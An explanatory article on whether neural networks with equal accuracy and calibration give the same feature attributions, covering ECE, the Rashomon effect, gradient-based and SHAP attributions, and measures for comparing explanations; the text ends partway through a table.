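# Do accuracy and calibration show whether two neural networks explain their decisions the same way?

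## What accuracy, calibration and explanations measure

Feature attribution explains a single decision of a machine learning model by scoring how much each part of the input, such as each pixel of a photograph or each entry in a patient's record, counted towards the output. Most of the standard methods for computing these scores date from 2013 to 2017. People who choose between two models usually compare accuracy, which is how often each model is right, and calibration, which is how well each model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Two neural networks can have the same accuracy and calibration while an attribution method credits their decisions to different parts of the same input.

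### Scores for a whole test set

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. A neural network classifier first computes a raw number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

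Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly. A network that gets 70 out of 100 right has an accuracy of 70%, whether it assigned high or low probabilities to its answers.

Medical studies with two possible outcomes tend to report the AUC, or "area under the curve". This is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it (*Recalibrating binary probabilistic classifiers*, 2025), with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the model can't tell the two groups apart, and 1.0 means it separates them perfectly. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that any strictly increasing rescaling leaves it unchanged. For example, halving every predicted probability, so that patients once at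 80% risk are now at 40%, does not change the AUC. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) counts this among the measure's main limitations.

Negative log-likelihood does depend on the size of the probabilities. For each test input, take the probability the model gave to the true class, take its logarithm and flip the sign; then average:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i(y_i)$$

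Log loss, or negative log-likelihood, is about 0.11 when a model gives the true class a probability of 0.9, 2.3 when it gives 0.1, and infinite when it gives zero. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, objects that the measure combines accuracy and calibration, so a better value could come from either. Accuracy and calibration can also move in opposite directions. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that a 110-layer image network's error on test images fell from 29% to 27% during a period of training when its test log loss was getting worse.

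Calibration is the property that log-likelihood mixes in with the rest. A model is calibrated if, among all the predictions it makes with confidence 0.8, 80% are correct, and likewise for every other level of confidence. With a finite test set nobody can check every level separately, so the usual measure, the expected calibration error (ECE), sorts predictions into $M$ bins of similar confidence. It then averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence across the bins, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its share of the $n$ predictions:

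$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a network makes 50 predictions with confidence 0.9 and 50 with confidence 0.6. It gets 80% of the first group right and 60% of the second.

| Confidence | Predictions | Share right | Gap | Weight | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.5 | 0.00 |

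The ECE is 0.05. The network is overconfident by ten points on half its predictions and exactly right about itself on the other half.

ECE has weaknesses that matter for comparing models. It depends on the number of bins. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) gives nine predictions whose ECE is 0.104 with five bins, and the same nine have an ECE of about 0.18 with ten. ECE also ignores every probability except the largest. A poor model can also have a low ECE. Pavlovic gives the example of a model that answers "cat, 70%" for every picture in a set of seven cats, two dogs and one toad. Its ECE is zero and its accuracy is 70%. The network in the table has the same accuracy (40 right plus 30 right) but a higher ECE, so the constant model looks better on these two measures even though it ignores what is in the picture.

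Guo and colleagues found that the large networks of their day were much worse calibrated than older, smaller ones. That is no longer a safe generalisation, because *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found families of later image networks that are both highly accurate and well calibrated. It is therefore not unusual for two networks to do well on both measures.

### Scores for the parts of one input

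The measures so far summarise a model's behaviour over many inputs, whereas an attribution concerns one input. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduces its method with a photograph of a cat and a dog. The heatmap of pixels that raised the score for "tiger cat" highlights the cat, and the heatmap for "boxer" highlights the dog. For a row in a table, the attribution is a short list of signed numbers. In an illustration from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a model predicts that a patient has the flu. The entries for sneezing and headache count towards that prediction, and the entry for "no fatigue" counts against it.

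Explanation methods calculate pixel scores in different ways. The simplest uses the gradient, the rate at which the class score would change if one pixel changed slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used the size of that rate as the pixel's score. Gradients can miss a feature that determined the network's output, because the gradient is zero if the output has levelled off at that input.

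Integrated Gradients is a repair for this. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, start from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, move in a straight line to the real input $x$, and add up the gradients met on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Integrated Gradients scores sum to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" gives the example of a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The gradient at $x = 2$ is zero, but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives $x$ the full credit of 1, because it adds up the gradients along the path from 0 to 2, including the half where the function rises.

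Occlusion measures how far a classifier's score drops when part of the image is covered, which requires no calculus. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to find which parts of a scene affected a classifier's output. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced, works backwards from the output. It divides each unit's share of the output score among the units that fed it, typically in proportion to their contributions, and keeps the total the same from layer to layer down to the pixels.

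Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which process an image as a stack of grids, each showing where some visual pattern occurs. It weights each grid in a late layer by how strongly the class score responds to it on average, adds the weighted grids together and keeps only the positive values. This produces a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells for some of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues tested. An earlier method, CAM, works only for networks with a particular final layer. A variant, Guided Grad-CAM, multiplies the coarse map by a fine-grained gradient map to show details such as a cat's stripes as well as the cat's location.

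LIME and SHAP can work from a model's inputs and outputs alone. LIME randomly removes parts of the input (words, or patches of similar pixels), records the model's output for each altered version, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on how much the model's expected output changes as features are revealed one at a time. Since the change for each feature can depend on which others have already been revealed, SHAP averages it over every possible order.

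Explanation methods measure different things and can give different results for the same model. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits the whole change in output to the first number. SHAP, which averages over the orders in which the numbers can be switched from baseline to input, credits each with half. They call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result over the other. A comparison of two models' attributions therefore has to use the same explanation method for both, because otherwise any differences may come from the methods rather than the models.

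### Why there are many good models

Training a neural network involves chance at several points. The weights start at random values, and the training examples are split into small batches in a shuffled order. Many networks also use dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. A number called the random seed determines these random choices. Training with the same data and code but a different seed produces different weights.

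The scores often barely change when training is repeated with different random choices. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained 100 copies of one image network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and let all three sources of chance vary. With batches of 32 images, mean test accuracy was 86.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points. Accuracy varied more among smaller networks that classified recordings of spoken letters, with a mean of 86.4% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

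The statistician Leo Breiman had named the general phenomenon in 2001. He called it the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, quotes his definition: there is often "a multitude of different descriptions" that reach about the same minimum error rate. Later authors turned "about the same" into a tolerance. If $L(f)$ is the loss of a model $f$, for example its error rate on held-out data, and $L^*$ is the lowest loss of any model under consideration, then the Rashomon set is

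$$R_\epsilon = \{\, f : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon \,\}$$

If the best accuracy is 87% and the tolerance is 0.01, the set includes every model with an accuracy of at least 86%. Nobody can list every qualifying weight setting of a neural network, so some experimenters train a pool of models and keep those within the tolerance. Others draw models from a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over the weights given the data.

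How many models count as "equally good" depends on $\epsilon$. *Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.05 for models that predict a car's next action. All 100 decision-tree models qualified, but only 32 of the 116 neural networks did. Which models qualify also depends on $L$. If $L$ is the error rate, two models in the set may have very different calibration errors, so researchers who want models matched on both need to limit the difference in calibration error separately.

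### Equal scores, equal predictions, equal explanations

Two models can be equally good without doing the same thing, though the two claims are easily confused. Models can match in three separate ways: they can have equal scores over a test set, equal predictions (the same label for each input), or equal explanations (similar attributions for each input).

Two classifiers with the same accuracy and calibration error can make different predictions. Suppose each classifies 90 of the same 100 inputs correctly and always assigns a confidence of 0.9. Both have an accuracy of 90% and an ECE of zero. If their errors fall on entirely different inputs, they give different labels on 20 of the 100. Apicella and colleagues measure this predictive disagreement across a Rashomon set as the share of test inputs on which at least two of its members differ.

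Equal predictions do not guarantee equal explanations. Two models might both diagnose a patient with the flu, one based almost entirely on sneezing and the other on headache. Sundararajan and colleagues require identical attributions for functionally equivalent networks, but such networks give equal outputs on every possible input, which is a much stronger condition than agreeing on the labels of a test set. To study differences in explanation separately from differences in prediction, Apicella and colleagues compare attributions only between models that gave the same label to the same input. They count how many of the highest-scoring features the two models share, which is one of several ways to measure explanation agreement. In their experiments, a larger Rashomon set did not necessarily mean more predictive disagreement or less explanation agreement, so none of these three measures can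 replace the others.

A classifier can also be accurate but decide on poor grounds, and its accuracy won't reveal this. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. Explanations of its predictions highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

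Whether equal scores imply equal explanations matters to a hospital that replaces the network reading its scans with a newer version. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, a guide to evidence and change control for such products, recommends looking beyond AUC to calibration and the Brier score, the mean squared gap between probabilities and outcomes. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* asks for calibration and clinical usefulness alongside AUC, which most of the studies it reviewed had reported as their main measure. This advice is sensible, but all these scores are calculated over a population of patients. A new network could match the old one on every score and still, as Apicella and colleagues point out, reach a different decision about the same person. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that showing doctors which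 part of an image led to a recommendation could help them learn a model's strengths and weaknesses and compensate for them. Even where the two networks reach the same decision, matching scores do not show that what doctors learned about the old network applies to the new one.

Scientists can rely on the same step when they train a network on their data and treat the heatmap as a finding about the world. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, for instance, uses layer-wise relevance propagation to study what is distinctive in the way a person walks. Such heatmaps can be a good source of hypotheses, but it is risky to treat the features one accurate model relied on as the causes of the outcome, since another equally accurate model may have relied on others. Breiman had a similar worry and imagined two statisticians whose models both pass the usual tests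 of fit yet give "different pictures of nature's mechanism". Rudin advises people who want to know about causes to use methods for variable importance and causal inference that do not depend on any single model.

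## Why models with equal scores can have different explanations

Accuracy, negative log-likelihood and ECE depend only on the probabilities a model outputs for each test input and on the true labels. Two models that output the same probabilities on a test set therefore get the same scores on it, even if their outputs differ on other inputs. Attributions also depend on a model's outputs for other inputs, almost none of which are in the test set. Gradients depend on outputs just around the test input, while Integrated Gradients, occlusion and SHAP depend on outputs for altered versions of it.

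### A feature that appears twice

Suppose a hospital's records list each patient's temperature in two columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which always hold the same standardised value. Three models sort patients into two classes. Each computes a single logit $z$ and gives the positive class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Their logits are $2x_1$, $2x_2$ and $x_1+x_2$, which are equal on every real record. For a patient with a 1 in both columns, all three logits are 2, which gives a probability of 0.88.

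Input-times-gradient, one of the simplest explanation methods, multiplies each feature's value by the gradient for that feature. It gives the three models different attributions for this patient.

| Logit | Probability at (1, 1) | Attribution at (1, 1) | Probability at (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2x_1$ | 0.88 | (2, 0) | 0.88 |
| $2x_2$ | 0.88 | (0, 2) | 0.50 |
| $x_1+x_2$ | 0.88 | (1, 1) | 0.73 |

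Cosine similarity is 1 for two attributions that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. It is 0 for (2, 0) and (0, 2). The last column of the table shows that the models are different functions, but no patient has a 1 in one column and a 0 in the other. A larger test set would not help tell them apart, because it would contain more records of the same kind.

The training data cannot determine which of the three models training produces either, since all three have the same training loss. The result depends on something else, such as a penalty on the squared weights, which favours $x_1+x_2$ because $1^2+1^2$ is less than $2^2$. Bensmail (2025), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, varied the strength of this kind of penalty in 10,000 linear classifiers that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity. Strongly and weakly penalised models differed by only 0.21 percentage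 points in mean accuracy. Yet the gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of 100 splits of the data for the strongly penalised models, and in none for the weakly penalised ones.

The example also works with attribution methods other than input-times-gradient. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) gives the same three attributions, because the gradient of a linear function is constant. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) derives the SHAP attribution of a feature in a linear model as the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its mean. If both features have a mean of zero, SHAP also gives (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1).

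This SHAP formula assumes that hidden features take values unrelated to the revealed ones. Another version of SHAP fills in the hidden features with values that fit the revealed ones. Revealing either column then reveals both, so all three models get (1, 1). This removes the disagreement, but it also assigns half the credit for the model $2x_1$ to a column that the model never uses.

Input-times-gradient also depends on how the inputs are coded. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows that a network's outputs and gradients stay the same if a constant is added to the inputs and the first-layer bias is adjusted to compensate. If the second column held the temperature plus 9, $x_1+x_2$ would become $x_1+x_2-9$ and make the same predictions, but its attribution for our patient would be (1, 10).

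### Changing the confidence but not the explanation

Conversely, two models can have the same explanations but different calibration. Halving the logit from $2x_1$ to $x_1$ lowers the probability at (1, 1) from 0.88 to 0.73. The attribution shrinks from (2, 0) to (1, 0) but keeps its direction. Accuracy stays the same because halving the logit does not change its sign. If every record is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) and the predictions match the labels 88% of the time, the original model has an ECE of zero and the halved one has an ECE of 0.15.

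Temperature scaling, a common way to recalibrate a trained network, divides all the logits by one constant $T$. It doesn't change the direction of attributions for a logit, because gradients, Integrated Gradients and SHAP values are all divided by $T$ too. With two classes, the gradient of the probability also keeps its direction, because it is a positive multiple of the logit's gradient. Integrated Gradients and SHAP values for a probability may change direction, because they combine outputs from several inputs, and temperature can change those outputs by different factors.

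With three or more classes, even the gradient of a probability can turn. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, write out the gradient of the loss. With the sign flipped, it is the gradient of the log-probability of class $i$:

$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j$$

Here $f_j$ is the logit of class $j$. The probabilities $p_j$ act as weights, and temperature scaling changes them. Suppose three classes have logits 4, 2 and 0. The first logit does not change with feature $a$ or $b$, the second rises by 1 per unit of $a$, and the third rises by 3 per unit of $b$. At temperature $T=1$, the gradient of the first class's log-probability with respect to $(a, b)$ is about (−0.12, −0.05), so $a$ matters more. At $T=2$ it is about (−0.12, −0.14), so $b$ matters more, even though the predicted class is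 the same.

Two networks can also have quite different logit heatmaps even if they give identical probabilities on every input. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding the same function $g(x)$ to all the logits leaves every softmax probability unchanged. Each logit's gradient, however, changes by $\nabla g$, which can be anything. This supports Apicella and colleagues' warning that low attribution agreement is not conclusive evidence of different causal mechanisms. Explaining the difference between two classes' logits avoids both this problem and the one caused by temperature, because $g$ cancels and temperature only rescales the difference.

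### Correlated features

Exact duplicate features are rare, but features often overlap. A model that relies more on $x_1$ than on $x_2$ has a twin that uses $x_1$ wherever the original uses $x_2$, and vice versa. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that if swapping the two features leaves the joint distribution of features and labels unchanged, the twin has the same expected loss as the original, but with the importances of the two features swapped. The same reasoning extends to accuracy and calibration, because both models have the same joint distribution of predicted probabilities and labels. Unlike the models in the hospital example, the twins can give the same patient different probabilities.

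Caraker and colleagues conclude that no ranking of such features can simultaneously match each model's own importances, stay the same across models, and order every pair. If one good model puts $x_1$ above $x_2$ and another puts $x_2$ above $x_1$, any fixed order for the pair is wrong about one of the models. The version of SHAP that respects correlations has the same limitation when the two features have equal causal effects. With duplicate columns, for instance, it produces a tie, so the pair has no order.

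The theorem is about importance over a whole dataset rather than for one decision, and the swapping argument needs exact symmetry between features. The paper's main illustration uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are correlated but hardly interchangeable. Experiments would have to show whether some good models rank income higher while others rank debt-to-income ratio higher.

Symmetry isn't essential, though. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, analyse linear regression without it. They take all the weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum and ask how far the weight on one feature can vary. The range widens as that feature's covariance with another feature grows. In the simplest case, with two features of variance 1, correlation $\rho$ and a negligible penalty on the weights, the weight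 can move from its best value by up to

$$\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\rho^2}}$$

At a correlation of 0.95 the range is 3.2 times as wide as for uncorrelated features, and at 0.99 it is 7.1 times as wide. If the range includes zero, the feature counts towards the prediction in some of these models and against it in others.

### Directions without data

All the hospital's records lie on the line $x_1=x_2$. The gradient (2, 0) is the sum of (1, 1), which runs along this line, and (1, −1), which is perpendicular to it. Likewise, (0, 2) is the sum of (1, 1) and (−1, 1). So the three models' gradients have the same component along the line and differ only in the perpendicular direction, in which patients don't vary.

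Most arrangements of pixels look like noise, and photographs occupy a thin region among them called the data manifold. Test scores depend on the model's output within this region, but a gradient can point out of it. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) propose that attributions are meaningful only if they point along the manifold. They test the idea on handwritten characters, small photographs, chest X-rays and retinal scans. Integrated Gradients and input-times-gradient tended to follow the manifold more closely than raw gradients did. A network could perform well on new data without its gradients following the manifold.

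Methods that remove features have the same difficulty. Setting $x_1$ to zero turns our patient into (0, 1), a record that cannot occur. The logit $2x_1$ then drops from 2 to 0, while $2x_2$ does not change. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that such tests measure how a model extrapolates rather than what the feature does. They trained a language model to fill in masked words, so that its training included inputs with missing words. The hospital could similarly add records with one column blanked out. The three models would then give different probabilities on its data, and their scores could differ too.

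### How different can the gradients be?

In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove that two classifiers can agree on every label and have almost completely unrelated gradients. (The ensembles of the title are groups of models that decline to answer when too few members agree.) Let $H(x)=\text{sign}(h(x))$ be a classifier with two labels, and let $g$ be any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function. Then for any margin $\epsilon>0$ there is a classifier $\hat H(x)=\text{sign}(\hat h(x))$ such that

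1. $\hat H(x)=H(x)$ for every input $x$, and
2. $\nabla\hat h(x)=\nabla g(x)$ for every $x$ more than $\epsilon/2$ from the decision boundary.

The proof constructs $\hat h$ from $g$. It adds a constant large enough to make $g$ positive where $H$ is positive, and subtracts one large enough to make $g$ negative where $H$ is negative. The labels then match those of $H$, and the gradient is still that of $g$ because constants have zero gradient. The resulting function jumps at the decision boundary, so within $\epsilon/2$ of the boundary the proof multiplies it by a factor that falls smoothly to zero.

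For example, let $h(x)=x$ and $g(x)=\sin x$. Away from the boundary at zero, $\hat h$ is $\sin x+1.1$ for positive $x$ and $\sin x-1.1$ for negative $x$. Both $h$ and $\hat h$ label $x=\pi$ as positive. But at that point $h$ has slope 1 and $\hat h$ has slope −1, so increasing $x$ slightly raises the output of $h$ and lowers that of $\hat h$.

The theorem is weaker than it may look. Its published wording suggests that one $\hat h$ works for every margin, but the proof constructs a new one for each. More importantly, the theorem preserves labels but not confidence. If we turn the outputs in the example into probabilities, the original model's confidence keeps rising as $x$ grows, while the new model's oscillates between 0.52 and 0.89. The two models have the same accuracy, but their log-likelihood and ECE can differ.

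A model's gradients at a finite set of test inputs can be changed to any values without changing its scores. For each test input $x_i$, we can add the function $b(x)\,v\cdot(x-x_i)$ to the logit, where $v$ is any vector and $b$ is a smooth bump that equals 1 near $x_i$ and falls to 0 before the next test input. The added function is zero at every test input, so the probabilities there stay the same, but the logit's gradient at $x_i$ changes by $v$. Srinivas and Fleuret get a similar effect by adding a ripple, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001 and its slope by as much as 10.

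Two models that give the same probabilities at every test input can have different gradients there only because their probabilities can differ between test inputs. If they gave the same probabilities throughout a neighbourhood of $x_i$, the gradients of those probabilities at $x_i$ would be equal.

### Model indeterminacy

In ordinary model development, many models can satisfy a developer's selection criteria, with nothing to justify choosing one over another. Brunet and colleagues call this "model indeterminacy". If the models differ only in the random seed, they call the cause underspecification. The Rashomon effect is broader and includes differences in model type and settings. The result can be "explanatory multiplicity", where the models give different explanations for the same person. Brunet and colleagues worry most about contradictions, where a feature raises an applicant's predicted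 risk under one model and lowers it under another.

They argue that the output, the gradient, and the distance to the nearest decision boundary at a given input can vary independently among models with equal scores. The output determines the prediction, many attributions are based on the gradient, and the boundary determines what an applicant would have to change to get a different decision. Two models can therefore give the same output but have different gradients and different distances to the boundary.

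To illustrate this, they trained 200 small networks on artificial data with two features, varying only the seed, and kept the best 3%, which had validation accuracies between 93.3% and 93.6%. At one point they singled out, the networks gave nearly the same probability, but their gradients pointed in very different directions. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (Ley, Tang and colleagues, 2023) shows the same thing on a standard toy dataset of two interlocking crescents.

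Brunet and colleagues then tested whether models that disagree about a prediction also disagree about its explanation. On three datasets of credit and insurance risk, they compared how much the models' probabilities varied for each applicant with how well the models' top five features matched. On two datasets there was almost no relationship, with rank correlations between −0.17 and 0.23, so an applicant about whom all the models agree may still get a different explanation from each. On the third, applicants with more varied predictions tended to have less consistent explanations, with correlations between −0.34 and −0.58.

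### Possible functions and trained networks

The mathematics proves that networks with equal scores can have different explanations, but it gives no reason to expect trained networks to differ as much as the constructed ones. Training does not pick at random from all the functions that fit the data, and it is unlikely to produce a ripple with $m=10{,}000$.

Srinivas and Fleuret ask why the logit gradients of ordinary networks tend to highlight recognisable objects when they could be anything. They suggest that a classifier's logits also contain a rough model of what the images in each class look like. To test this, they trained image networks with penalties that made this hidden model better or worse. Improving the hidden model produced gradients that were better at identifying unimportant pixels than an ordinary network's, but lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. Worsening it also lowered accuracy,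 to 75%, but made the gradients noisier. The experiment supports their explanation, but they leave open why ordinary training produces such a model.

Other evidence points to regularities that the loss does not require. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) reports that shifts common to all of a network's logits reflect the image's contrast and sharpness, even though they do not change the probabilities. It attributes this to a bias in the training procedure. If training has biases like this, networks trained with the same procedure may be more alike than their scores require.

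The credit and insurance results suggest that this happens to some extent. When Brunet and colleagues compared networks that differed only in their seed, at least one of an applicant's top three features changed sign in 0.2% to 7.9% of comparisons, depending on the dataset and the version of SHAP. The set of top three features, counting their signs, differed in 36% to 72% of comparisons.

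## How two explanations are compared

When Brunet and colleagues retrained credit and insurance models, an applicant's most important features rarely switched between raising and lowering the model's output, but the list of the top three often changed. Whether two such explanations count as similar therefore depends on whether one compares the direction of each feature's effect or the top three features.

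Suppose two models explain the same decision over six features with the attributions

$$a=(0.9,\ 0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.2,\ 0.1,\ 0),\qquad b=(0.5,\ 0.9,\ 0,\ 0.1,\ 0.2,\ 0.3)$$

Both explanations give 70% of the total to the first two features, but they rank those two in opposite order. Their rankings of the other four features are also the reverse of each other.

### Overlap and rank

Top-$k$ overlap takes the $k$ features with the largest absolute attributions in each explanation, $A_k$ and $B_k$, and finds the share they have in common:

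$$O_k=\frac{|A_k\cap B_k|}{k}$$

For $a$ and $b$, this score is 0 when $k=1$, because the models have different leading features. It is 1 when $k=2$, 0.67 when $k=3$ and 0.5 when $k=4$. Changing $k$ can turn complete disagreement into complete agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) defines stricter versions that count a feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign, or both. With the same-rank rule, the score for $k=2$ drops from 1 to 0.

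Intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index, divides the shared features by all the features in either set:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The top-3 sets share two features and contain four in total, so their IoU is 0.5. For image heatmaps, researchers usually compute IoU on the brightest pixels, such as the top 20%. If both sets are the same size, IoU equals $O_k/(2-O_k)$, where $O_k$ is the top-$k$ overlap, so pairs of maps rank in the same order under both measures. If the cutoff is a fixed brightness, one map may have a much larger bright region than the other, which lowers the IoU even when the larger region contains all of the smaller one.

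Spearman correlation uses the whole ranking. With $r_i$ for the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks, and no ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The ranks in $a$ are 1 to 6 and those in $b$ are 2, 1, 6, 5, 4, 3. The squared differences add up to 22, so $\rho=1-132/210=0.37$. A value of 1 means the same order, and −1 the reverse. Spearman correlation gives unimportant features as much weight as important ones: 18 of the 22 comes from the third and sixth features, whose attributions never exceed 0.3. In a photograph, most of the ranking may concern background pixels with scores close to zero.

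The comparison also depends on whether one ranks the attributions themselves or their absolute values. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), an early study that compared heatmaps using numerical scores, reported both. With absolute values, a pixel that counts strongly against a class ranks alongside one that counts strongly for it.

Rank-biased overlap is a compromise that uses the whole ranking but gives more weight to the top. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, average the overlaps at every depth, with weights that shrink by a factor $p=1-1/d$ at each step:

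$$\text{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d}p^{\ell-1}O_\ell+p^d$$

For $a$ and $b$ this comes to 0.73.

### Scores that use the size of attributions

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two attributions:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

For our pair, the cosine similarity is $0.94/1.20=0.78$. The first two features supply 0.90 of the 0.94, so the reversed order of the other four barely affects the result. Cosine similarity also does not depend on the overall size of the attributions, whereas Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, does. The distance is 0.72 here and would be 0.36 if both models' attributions were half as large. If temperature scaling halves a network's logits, its logit attributions before and after have a cosine similarity of 1 but a Euclidean distance above zero.

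The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on image quality. It compares two maps through a small window that moves across both, and averages the results. For one window,

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{c_1+2m_a m_b}{c_1+m_a^2+m_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_2+2v_{ab}}{c_2+v_a+v_b}$$

where $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the means of the two maps, $v_a$ and $v_b$ their variances, $v_{ab}$ their covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants that prevent division by zero. The first factor compares brightness and the second compares pattern. If we treat the six features as a single window, the brightness factor is 1, because both means are 0.33, and the pattern factor is about 0.51.

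SSIM can make two models' explanations look less alike or more alike than they are. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for given means and non-negative covariance, the expected absolute value of SSIM is lowest when the maps have zero covariance, as random noise does. Raw gradients are often noisy, and this noise can give two models a low SSIM even if they use the same evidence. Where both maps are blank, the window scores 1 because only the constants remain in the formula, so two heatmaps with small highlights in different places can have a high average.

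### Maps as distributions

KL and Wasserstein distances treat a map as a fixed amount of credit spread over the features. The attributions must be non-negative and add up to 1, so we divide $a$ and $b$ by 2 to get $p$ and $q$. The KL divergence is

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero for identical maps and has no upper limit. It is infinite for our pair because $b$ assigns no credit to the third feature, which has 15% of the credit in $a$. The usual fix is to add a tiny constant to every share. The divergence is 2.63 with a constant of $10^{-8}$ and 1.25 with $10^{-4}$, so most of the score depends on a constant unrelated to either model.

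The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one map into the other, where work is the amount of credit moved times the distance it travels:

$$W(p,q)=\min_{T}\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}\,D_{ij}$$

Here $T_{ij}$ is the credit moved from feature $i$ to feature $j$, and $D_{ij}$ is the distance between those features. If the six features are pixels in a row, one unit apart, the distance between the explanations is 0.70. This measure suits images, because two explanations are close if a highlight shifts by two pixels and far apart if it crosses the picture. It makes no sense for the columns of a table unless their order means something. If we place the sixth feature between the third and fourth, the distance between the explanations falls to 0.40, although no attribution has changed.

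Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, tested several of these scores on artificial maps. They moved a bright spot across a small image and, separately, added increasing noise. All the scores they tested, including Spearman, SSIM and Wasserstein distance, showed a growing difference in both tests, so passing such tests is not enough to single out one score. They chose Spearman, partly because earlier work had used it and partly because Wasserstein distance required a lot of computation.

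### Scores for unrelated explanations

On some measures, two unrelated explanations can score 0.5, so that score doesn't always indicate partial agreement. Two random sets of $k$ features out of $d$ share $k^2/d$ features on average, so their expected top-$k$ overlap is $k/d$. For two top-10 lists, the overlap expected by chance is 0.5 with 20 features but only 0.01 with 1,000.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, put the chance level of IoU at 0.020 for the top 20 of 512 positions in a DNA sequence. The chance level is about 0.11 for the brightest 20% of a large image. Spearman correlation averages zero for unrelated rankings, but some researchers rescale it to $(\rho+1)/2$ so that it runs from 0 to 1, which gives unrelated maps an average score of 0.5.

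Han and Kim correct a score $s$ for its chance level $\pi$ with the formula

$$\frac{s-\pi}{1-\pi}$$

which gives 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The table applies it to the six-feature example. The chance level is the average score when the values in $b$ are shuffled at random.

| Score | $a$ and $b$ | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 overlap | 0.00 | 0.17 | −0.20 |
| Top-2 overlap | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
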